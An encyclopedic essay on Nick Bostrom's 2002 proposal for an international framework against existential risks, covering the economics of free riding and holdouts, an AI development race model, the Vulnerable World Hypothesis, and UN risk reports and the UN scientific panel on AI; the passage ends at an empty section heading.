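# Bostrom's 2002 call for an international framework against existential risks, and what followed

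## What Bostrom proposed in 2002

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Common examples are all-out nuclear war, an engineered plague, a large asteroid and a badly designed artificial intelligence. In *Existential Risks*, a paper of March 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition and ranked the dangers he identified. The paper ended with policy advice, including that countries should build an institutional framework for reducing such risks together and sharing the cost. Governments have since created a UN scientific panel on AI, an asteroid warning network and several AI safety institutes, and have held a series of AI summits.

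The paper began as a talk to the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit devoted to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines atom by atom. *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre Bostrom later founded at Oxford, places the talk in Palo Alto between 20 and 22 April 2001. According to the Foresight Institute's programme (2001), Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous, opened both full days, and the Singularity Institute, a young organisation working on machine superintelligence, held a session on Saturday. That setting partly explains the choice of examples. The abstract in the first draft of *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom (2001) emailed round in May, names nanotechnology and machine intelligence but not nuclear war, which the published abstract mentions first. The *Journal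 of Evolution and Technology* published the paper on 1 March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the subject, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper. Scientists had asked for international control of particular dangers long before. Albert Einstein, for example, wanted a supranational organisation to have sole authority to possess nuclear weapons. Bostrom grouped every route to extinction and every permanent loss of humanity's potential into one category, and asked for action on all of it.

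### The definition and the list of threats

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people a risk threatens, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. An endurable harm is one from which the victims can recover or with which they can cope. A terminal harm kills them or cripples their prospects for good. His grid has six cells, with an example in each:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
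|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's subject is the bottom right-hand cell of the grid. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Probability is a third dimension, separate from the grid, so a very unlikely event can still be an existential risk. A world war with conventional weapons would not be severe enough to qualify, nor would a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

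The second half of the definition has drawn criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, based on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology.) The objection matters because everyone is supposed to share the cost of the scheme, and taxpayers may reasonably decline to pay to protect a future they do not want. It has much less force against the first half, because people can want to avoid extinction without a theory of posthuman potential. A framework confined to extinction would still cover most of the dangers on Bostrom's list.

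That list has four parts. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops further. In a "shriek", it develops into something narrow and undesirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses whatever was worth having. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, in which someone releases self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that consume or poison the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, and third was the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, ahead of an engineered virus, and a flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks. Natural disease and asteroids were near the bottom. He thought it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below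 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion.

After listing the risks, Bostrom turned to institutions for two reasons. Humanity cannot learn to manage these risks by trial and error, because it may not survive the first error. Existing institutions also grew out of experience with smaller disasters, so there is no strong reason to trust them with existential risks. He added that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse inaction against a major existential risk, a claim few governments would endorse even now.

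### What section 9.2 asks for

The call is section 9.2 of the paper, "Create a framework for international action". Its two short paragraphs each contain a separate argument for what can be called the 2002 framework.

Protection against existential risks is a global public good, which means it benefits every country whether or not that country helped to pay for it. If one country pays to deflect an asteroid, it saves all the others too, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay. Because of this free riding, countries usually provide too little of a public good. Bostrom therefore wanted, ideally, an institutional framework through which all people would share the cost and responsibility fairly. If that proved impossible, he still wanted some system that supplied risk reduction "in something approaching optimal amounts". He did not say how much that is, but in standard welfare economics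 it is the point at which a little more protection would cost as much as it is worth to all its beneficiaries together. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that the harm from an existential disaster is much greater once future generations count, so on his view the optimal amount could be very large.

Bostrom's other argument would hold even if money were unlimited. Many existential risks hardly shrink when one country acts, or even when most countries do. If most states banned some destructive form of nanotechnology and enforced the ban, but a few less scrupulous ones carried on, the majority would be little safer, since a single release could be enough to cause disaster. Paying holdouts to join may not work either. These are states or companies that stay outside an agreement, either to keep their freedom of action or to be paid for joining. When a treaty is worth little without every signature,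 each country can demand a high price for its own, and Bostrom warned that such bargaining could prevent a treaty that would leave everybody better off. He did not model the bargaining, and only cited a textbook on welfare economics and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

The two arguments are distinct. One rich country willing to pay for everyone could solve the money problem, at least for a danger like an asteroid, but its money would not stop the work of a laboratory in a country that refuses to end it.

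In Section 9.5, Bostrom suggested more broadly that security policy should gradually move away from seeking national security through unilateral strength and towards an integrated international security system that can prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought nanotechnology might require a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons had. He was not confident that one would arrive in time, since people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it had happened anyway.

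Some pieces of such a system already existed in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspected civilian nuclear material to check that states did not divert it to weapons. Nearly every state had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, but India, Pakistan and Israel had not. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to check compliance had broken down in 2001. Astronomers were searching for hazardous asteroids through surveys such as NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Tracking programme, and Bostrom recommended more money for these surveys because only a small fraction of the asteroids had been catalogued. He did not discuss the nuclear agency or the weapons treaties, and wrote that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on nuclear war. Each of these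 arrangements dealt with a single danger, and no intergovernmental body was responsible for existential risk as a whole.

### What the call leaves open

Section 9.2 contains very little institutional design. It doesn't name a body or specify powers, a budget, members or a voting rule. The passage on international security in section 9.5 ends by stating that the choice of particular policies is beyond the scope of the paper. The most concrete new institution in the paper is a small public watchdog that could commission outside reviews of physics experiments with some conceivable chance of destroying the planet. At the time, researchers with a stake in such experiments were reviewing them ad hoc.

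Bostrom lists a misguided world government that permanently halts progress among his "crunches" and a repressive global regime among his "shrieks". An international body strong enough to hold every state to an agreement would have some of the powers that make those outcomes possible, but Section 9.2 proposes no limits on it.

Readers familiar with present-day debates will notice a larger gap on AI. The worked example in section 9.2 and the long hypothetical case in section 9.3 both concern nanotechnology. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the threats, but in section 9.4 he recommended reaching it early. He based this on what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If superintelligence came first,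 it could advise on policy and help build defences against destructive nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) again concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The argument for developing superintelligence first depends on the assumption that delay would do little to make it safer. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence brings disaster and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first, goes well and removes the other danger, humanity survives with probability 1 − *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must get through both, and the probability is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*), which is always lower. But this comparison uses the same *s* in both cases, and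 delay could lower *s* by allowing more safety research. Suppose, with invented figures, that *n* is 10 per cent and that the extra years of research would cut *s* from 30 to 20 per cent. Developing superintelligence first then gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, and waiting gives 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Under many settings of his models, he still favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. However, the models count only the interests of people now alive. He leaves for later work the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations and makes existential risk a central concern.

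AI institutions can still reasonably be compared with the 2002 framework, which was meant for existential risks in general and so includes superintelligence. But an agreement to slow AI development could satisfy section 9.2 and conflict with section 9.4. The text also doesn't support the idea that Bostrom called for AI regulation in 2002 and that governments later did what he asked.

### Five tests for later institutions

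The paper contains no blueprint, so comparing its proposal with later institutions requires criteria. The five tests below are an interpretation of the paper; Bostrom did not set them out himself. The first four are based on section 9.2. The fifth covers enforcement and verification (how parties to an agreement check that the others comply), and is based on remarks scattered through sections 9.3 to 9.5.

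| Test | Question for each institution | Basis in the 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does it deal with existential risks, or only with lesser harms? | The framework is for existential risk reduction as such (9.2) |
| Cost-sharing | Do countries share the cost and responsibility fairly? | The ideal of fair shares (9.2) |
| Amount of risk reduction | Does it lower the risk by anything near the optimal amount? | The fallback if fair shares fail (9.2) |
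| Inclusion | Does it include those able to cause the harm? | The less scrupulous countries that forge ahead (9.2) |
| Verification with enforcement | Can members detect a breach, and can they do anything about it? | Monitoring and pressure on refusers (9.3), limits of bans (9.4), a security system that prevents arms races (9.5) |

The tests are not equally important. Bostrom was willing to give up fair cost-sharing if there was enough protection without it, so an institution that one country pays for can fail the second test and still do most of what he wanted. The third test matters most and is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the probability of an event that has never happened. In practice one has to use substitutes, such as the share of large asteroids that astronomers have found or the number of warheads that states have dismantled. Inclusion matters little for asteroids,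 which nobody causes, but a great deal for engineered viruses and AI. Bostrom wrote mostly about countries, but his case in section 9.3 starts in a leading laboratory, and for AI the inclusion test has to cover companies too.

The paper's most demanding and least comfortable proposals concern the fifth test. Bostrom imagines a nanotechnology agreement with a thorough monitoring programme, whose members first put pressure on states that refuse to join. As a last resort, he would allow a powerful state or a coalition to use force, even preemptively, where a refusal would probably lead to existential catastrophe. He did not want every agreement to be this strict. He thought that rules some people break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But a single breach involving machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity, and he doubted that any ban could be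 fully effective in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. How much verification an institution needs therefore depends on how much damage a single violation could do.

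## Why countries acting alone supply too little protection

Bostrom left the details of his two arguments to the works he cited: Inge Kaul's 1999 volume on global public goods, Allan Feldman's textbook on welfare economics and Schelling's book on bargaining. Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow.

### Free riding

Suppose ten equal countries face a common danger, and a programme to protect them all would cost $30 billion. The protection is worth $5 billion to each country, or $50 billion in total, so the programme is worth having. Yet no country will buy it alone, because it would pay $30 billion for a benefit of $5 billion. If all ten split the bill equally, each pays $3 billion and comes out $2 billion ahead.

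Each country would do better still by staying out while the others pay. Nine countries could split the cost at 3.33 each and still gain, and the tenth would get its benefit of 5 without paying. Seven could also gain slightly, but six would only break even. If five or more governments stayed out in the hope that others would pay, the rest would lose money by going ahead.

The incentive is worse when countries can buy protection in small amounts. Each unit of spending then produces about 1.67 units of benefit spread over ten countries, so the country that spends it gets back only 0.17. It is therefore better off spending nothing, whatever the others do. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because each country follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) pointed out that an international system without a central authority may be unable to sustain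 the efficient outcome in such a game, and will fail to do so if the game is played only once.

Because governments deal with each other repeatedly, a country that cheats can expect retaliation later, but retaliation works better in trade than in protection against catastrophe. A government can respond to a broken trade deal with tariffs on the offender alone. If it responds to free riding on asteroid defence by closing its own telescopes, it endangers itself as well.

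Sharing the cost fairly also requires information that governments have reason to hide, a standard problem in the welfare economics that Feldman's textbook covers. Suppose each country pays in proportion to the benefit it reports. A country that reports 1 instead of 5 cuts its bill from 3 to about 0.65. If all ten do the same, the reported benefits add up to only 10, and a programme costing 30 appears to cost more than it is worth.

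Free riding between countries is only part of the problem. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh adds that future people cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance, that firms earn more from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards, and that voters rarely notice when prevention averts a disaster. Bostrom had made the point about future people in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), arguing that even a world state might capture only a small part of the benefit of reducing existential risk, because most of the beneficiaries have not been born. International institutions could therefore end free riding between countries and still spend far less on reducing these risks than he would consider optimal.

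Even people who give no weight to future generations may have reason to spend a great deal on reducing existential risk. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who has modelled the existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified for the sake of people now alive, and his baseline figure is above 8 per cent. The results depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

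### Holdouts

Now suppose that the protection works only if all ten countries sign, so each has a veto. The total benefit is still 50 and the cost 30, which leaves a joint surplus of 20. One country announces that it will sign only for a net gain of 8. The others would still gain by agreeing, since the remaining 12 gives each of them 1.33. A second country makes the same demand, which leaves the other eight with 0.5 each. When a third demands 8, the claims total 24, more than the surplus. The deal fails, although an equal split would have given every country 2.

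Schelling's work on bargaining explains why the three countries may not back down. A negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to compromise. A government whose parliament has forbidden it to accept less than 8 can truthfully say that it cannot go lower. If only one country binds itself this way, it gets its 8, but if all three do so before hearing of one another's plans, they all lose.

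Paying countries to join has another drawback, because rewarding them for giving up dangerous programmes also gives them a reason to start one. But holdouts have much less power when the others can manage without them. If nine countries can provide nearly as much protection as ten, they can go ahead without the greediest member, and that member knows it. This is partly why many treaties take effect once a set number of states has ratified them. Bostrom's pessimism about bargaining therefore applies mainly where one country's absence can ruin the result.

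### When most countries act and one does not

Bostrom wrote that action by most countries may not substantially reduce many existential risks. Whether this is true depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose each of ten countries has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If nine countries eliminate their own risk, 1 per cent remains, so they have removed almost nine-tenths of the yearly risk without the tenth country's consent.

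That is a large improvement, but a risk of 1 per cent a year still amounts to roughly 40 per cent over fifty years. If nobody had acted, the fifty-year risk would have been above 99 per cent.

The gain can shrink or disappear if scientists and investors who can no longer operate in the nine countries move to the tenth. If all the risk moves with them, the total yearly risk returns to 9.6 per cent, and if half of it moves, the total is about 5.4 per cent. The nine countries also achieve little if most of the risk was already in the tenth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in each of the nine and 9 per cent in the tenth, the total is about 9.8 per cent, and the nine can reduce it only to 9 per cent.

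The self-replicating machines in Bostrom's example are a more extreme case. If each country that allows them has a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster within a year, bans in nine of ten countries reduce the total risk only from near certainty to 90 per cent. His claim is strongest for dangers like this, and for knowledge or software that crosses borders easily. It is much weaker for accidents at large, specialised facilities, where each closure removes some risk and rebuilding elsewhere takes years.

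### Barrett's five kinds of public good

These examples differ in whose effort decides the outcome. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, uses that difference to sort global public goods into five types. He gives asteroids, polio and climate change as examples of problems that call for such goods, and the table adds the engineered virus and the aircraft collisions.

| Type | What determines the level of protection | Example of a hazard | What to expect |
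|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable state, or a small group | An asteroid heading for Earth | A rich state may pay for everyone |
| Weakest link | The state that contributes least | Polio | Most states do their part, but some need help |
| Aggregate effort | The combined efforts of all states | Climate change | Widespread free riding |
| Mutual restraint | States refraining from a dangerous activity | An engineered virus | Temptation to cheat, so verification matters |
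| Coordination | States following the same standard | Collisions between aircraft | Agreements largely enforce themselves |

An asteroid is the easiest of the serious dangers to deal with politically. In the first example above, a country that valued the programme at 35 instead of 5 would pay the full 30 itself. Free riding would not stop the programme but might delay it, because if two countries each valued it at 35, each could wait for the other to pay.

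Polio is different because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. A government has good reason to eliminate polio at home if every other government will do the same, since eradication would let it stop vaccinating. When eradication fails, the cause is often war or a weak health service, and the remedy is money and practical help. With climate change, every tonne of emissions adds to warming wherever it comes from, so the effort can succeed without any one country, but each has a reason to do less than its share.

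Coordination is simpler still, as in Barrett's example of international time. Once other countries have adopted a standard, a country that departs from it mostly inconveniences itself, so no one needs to inspect for compliance.

Bostrom's nanotechnology ban combines the difficult features of two types: it requires mutual restraint, and it is only as strong as its weakest link.

A single danger can also involve several of these types. In a pandemic, one laboratory may develop a vaccine for the whole world, while early warning depends on the country with the poorest disease surveillance. A single framework for all existential risks would have to allow for these differences, because a fund that suits asteroid defence would do little to stop a secret weapons programme.

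### Racing to be first

Restraint is especially hard when there is a large prize for finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

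A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises with *μ*, which measures how much skill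 matters relative to cutting corners.

The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
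| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions. When every team can see every capability, the leader can be careful if its nearest rival is far behind, but if the rival is close, the leader has to cut precautions too to stay ahead. Throughout the model, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. However, more information does not always increase the risk. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both.

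The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, so this result is not an argument against having inspectors check whether teams are taking the precautions they promised. The teams in the model cannot make such promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups build trust, merge their projects or agree to move away from the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that secrecy can make agreement harder. The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and one choice of safety level. It explains how careful developers might be drawn into taking risks, but its percentages are not estimates of the actual danger from AI.

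### From sharing costs to governing the world

In 2002 Bostrom wanted countries to share costs and persuade holdouts. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers what it would take to secure the world against dangerous inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require scarce material that is hard to produce. If people had been able to make them from glass, metal and a battery, he argues, no ordinary government could have prevented the destruction of cities.

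Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world has no reliable way to solve serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would be willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

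Different dangers would require different powers. If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, states would need extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that uploads video and sound for software to analyse, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. If the danger came from states with strong reasons to strike first, domestic surveillance would not solve the problem and might make it worse. The world would then need an authority able to bind states that want to break an agreement or refuse to join one. He places a race to build superintelligence in this category, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

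This proposal is far more demanding than a fund with fair contributions. Bostrom argues for preparing early because agreements take too long to reach once a danger is obvious. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay them for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. His main example is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He recommends starting with modest measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, but warns that they would protect against only some of the dangers.

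### The danger of a lasting tyranny

Bostrom accepts that an authority no country could defy might itself ruin humanity's future. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Today, people can compare governments, and some can leave a bad one. His 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive global regime, so an institution would fail by his own standard if it removed a 10 per cent risk of extinction but created a 12 per cent risk of permanent tyranny.

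Cremer and Kemp say that existential risk research has to address the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe, and they want to make the field's policy recommendations more democratic. They think the dominant approach doesn't match most people's values and is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. If they are right, the people with most influence over an emergency authority could include some of those it most needs to restrain. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

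Bostrom replies that the authority would need only enough power to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies. Surveillance could have safeguards, such as a design that works only with permission from several independent parties. A system that well-meaning people build carefully in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is one that a frightened government builds during a crisis. If some extra risk of tyranny remained, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

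These replies are more convincing about surveillance than about world government. Technical controls can limit who sees a recording, but they cannot guarantee that an authority strong enough to override every state will stay within its mandate. Bostrom's hypothesis also allows the necessary power to come from one dominant superpower, and he does not require it to use only fully legitimate means, which would do little to reassure Cremer and Kemp. He does not say whether stronger global governance would be desirable overall.

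## The United Nations: general risk reports and a scientific panel on AI

The United Nations is the obvious place to look for the framework Bostrom called for in 2002, though it has nothing like the authority he considered in 2019. Nearly every state belongs to it, members fund its regular budget roughly according to their means, and the Security Council can make decisions that bind them all. Since 2021, work by UN officials and governments on global risks of every kind has led to two survey reports, and their work on AI has led to a scientific panel and an annual conference. The general work is closer in scope to what Bostrom wanted, but the AI work has gone further towards a permanent institution.

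### How rarely UN documents mentioned existential risk

Shortly before either route began, Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was giving these threats too little attention. They urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, modelled on existing efforts against nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

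Ninety-seven is a tiny number for such a large archive, though the count can miss work done under another name. UN committees had discussed asteroids for years, for example, mostly as a technical matter for space agencies. The near-absence of existential risk as a category is harder to explain this way, because officials could hardly have worked on it as a whole without giving it a name.

According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, only a handful of studies have examined whether the UN or existing international law is fit to deal with global catastrophic risks. One of them, Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article, examines the UN's capability to manage existential risks, concentrating on AI.

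Some UN staff have since addressed existential risk directly. In 2023 UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential". They later commissioned a longer review, which researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worked on. These are expert papers and don't commit governments to any action.

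### What became of the 2021 proposals

In 2020, for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on the world's common problems. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*. Moorhouse and Balwit (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, highlight four of its proposals: a Global Risk Report, an Emergency Platform for large crises, a Declaration on Future Generations, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council. The council, a UN organ that has had no work since the 1990s, would represent future generations.

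The link to Bostrom is fairly direct. Moorhouse and Balwit recount that the UN sought advice from Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Ord pointed out that "future generations" means more than today's young people, and said that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Guterres could propose new bodies and instruments, but each needed the agreement of the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

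The Assembly responded in September 2024 with the Pact for the Future, a long declaration that governments adopted at a summit in New York, along with an attached Declaration on Future Generations. Guterres had wanted the Emergency Platform to be a standing arrangement for bringing governments, agencies and companies together as soon as a major crisis broke out, whatever its cause. Under Action 54 of the Pact, he later undertook to deliver only standard operating procedures for the UN's own response to "complex global shocks".

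Even the original platform would have done little about the dangers on Bostrom's list, because it was a way of responding once a crisis had begun. That could save many lives in the early weeks of a pandemic, but most of the work against an existential risk has to come earlier. The proposal for a Global Risk Report, which survived, was better suited to that earlier work.

### The Global Risk Report

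In a questionnaire prepared with a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, the United Nations (2024) promised results before the summit of September 2024, but the first edition came out on 3 July 2025. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, co-chairs The Independent Panel, a group on pandemic preparedness. In the Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* (2025), she welcomed the attention to links between risks and noted that a natural or man-made outbreak could lead to economic crisis and geopolitical tension.

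The United Nations (2024) and its partners read more than 40 existing risk reports, listed over 100 risks and cut the list to 28. They then ran an online survey between February and May 2024. They received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. They discarded the rest, mostly because people had left too many questions unanswered. The sample includes one response from each of 83 governments.

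Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the effects would be, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the two ratings into an importance score. They also asked how well multilateral institutions (those with many member states, such as the UN) could identify each risk, make it less likely and limit the damage. The average of those three ratings is the preparedness score. The table shows the risks with the highest and lowest importance scores, and the risks in between that are closest to those on Bostrom's list.

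| Risk | Rank for importance | Importance score | Preparedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

This scoring method gives too little weight to existential risks. The importance scores appear to be the product of the likelihood and severity ratings, which would make 49 the maximum. A harm rated 6 for both would then score 36, while a less likely danger that would kill everybody, rated 3 for likelihood and 7 for severity, would score only 21. Because severity stops at 7, human extinction can rate only one point higher than a severe disaster that humanity survives. Bostrom's grid has a separate column for terminal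 harm to avoid this problem.

The definitions make the ranking even harder to interpret. The "space-based event" in last place could be a solar flare that knocks out satellites or an asteroid impact. Biorisks include any outbreak of disease in people, animals or plants. The examples of harm from AI are inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. They do not include loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. A respondent who ranked AI seventeenth may therefore never have considered whether it could end humanity.

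About 46 per cent of the survey's respondents were in Europe or North America, and only 15 per cent were in the two Asian regions that hold more than half the world's people. Many had ties to the UN. The civil society groups were UN-accredited, and the companies came from the UN's Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme. The respondents' preference for joint action by governments over any other response is therefore not very surprising. Each person rated preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks, so each risk received about 200 ratings at most. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in those scores probably mean very little.

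Two results are still informative. When respondents named the main barriers to managing risk, they chose weak governance or coordination 1,568 times and lack of political consensus 1,388 times. Inadequate funding came seventh, with 640. That fits Bostrom's view that money alone is not enough. Respondents also rated institutions close to the average for making AI's dangers less likely and for limiting the damage, but well below average for identifying those dangers, at 4.2 against an average of 4.7. If they were right, the most obvious gap was in knowledge, and a scientific panel was a sensible way to start filling it.

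The researchers labelled 11 risks "global vulnerabilities", meaning that respondents thought the risks were important and that institutions were poorly prepared for them. AI, pandemics and biorisks were on the list, but weapons of mass destruction and large-scale war were not. In response, Guterres promised to set up a team on misinformation at once, finish the procedures for global shocks by December 2025, and publish a second report by December 2026. Misinformation, which he promised to address first, is a serious problem but well short of an existential risk.

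The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its second report, which came out on 15 September 2026. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), 36 per cent of respondents thought that large-scale war could affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent expected this within seven years. Climate inaction still ranked first for importance. Worries about AI had risen sharply since 2024, while biorisks and pandemics had fallen the most in rated importance, though there is no reason to think that they had become much less dangerous.

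Confidence in institutions had not improved. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, and cybersecurity ranked 26th. Guterres wrote in the foreword, quoted by allAfrica, that people now saw the responsible institutions as "less able to act". About 86 per cent of respondents said funding for risk reduction was too low.

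Both editions record what informed people fear, which is useful for setting an agenda, and the change between 2024 and 2026 is itself a warning. But a survey cannot establish how probable a catastrophe is or how much a given measure would reduce the risk. Opinions also shift with the news, as the fall in concern about pandemics suggests. On AI, the UN has tried to provide scientific assessment as well.

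### From a proposed agency to a panel

In June 2023, after several AI developers had compared the danger of their technology to nuclear war, Guterres said that the world must take their warnings seriously (quoted in *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?*). A month later the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Fung reported for CNN, in *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI*, that Guterres supported a new international body to help govern the technology because of its "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". By then he was using Bostrom's vocabulary, but only for AI.

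The plan became more modest. Guterres appointed an advisory body in October 2023. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and measures to help poorer countries. It did not recommend an agency that could monitor AI developers or enforce rules, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

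Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. It had already agreed in 2024 to a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list of members, and the General Assembly appoints them. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, which took office in February 2026. In its press release on the Panel's first report, the United Nations (2026) stressed that members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. They come from 37 countries and include economists, doctors and physicists as well as computer scientists. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer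 of modern AI who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

### What the Panel is allowed to do

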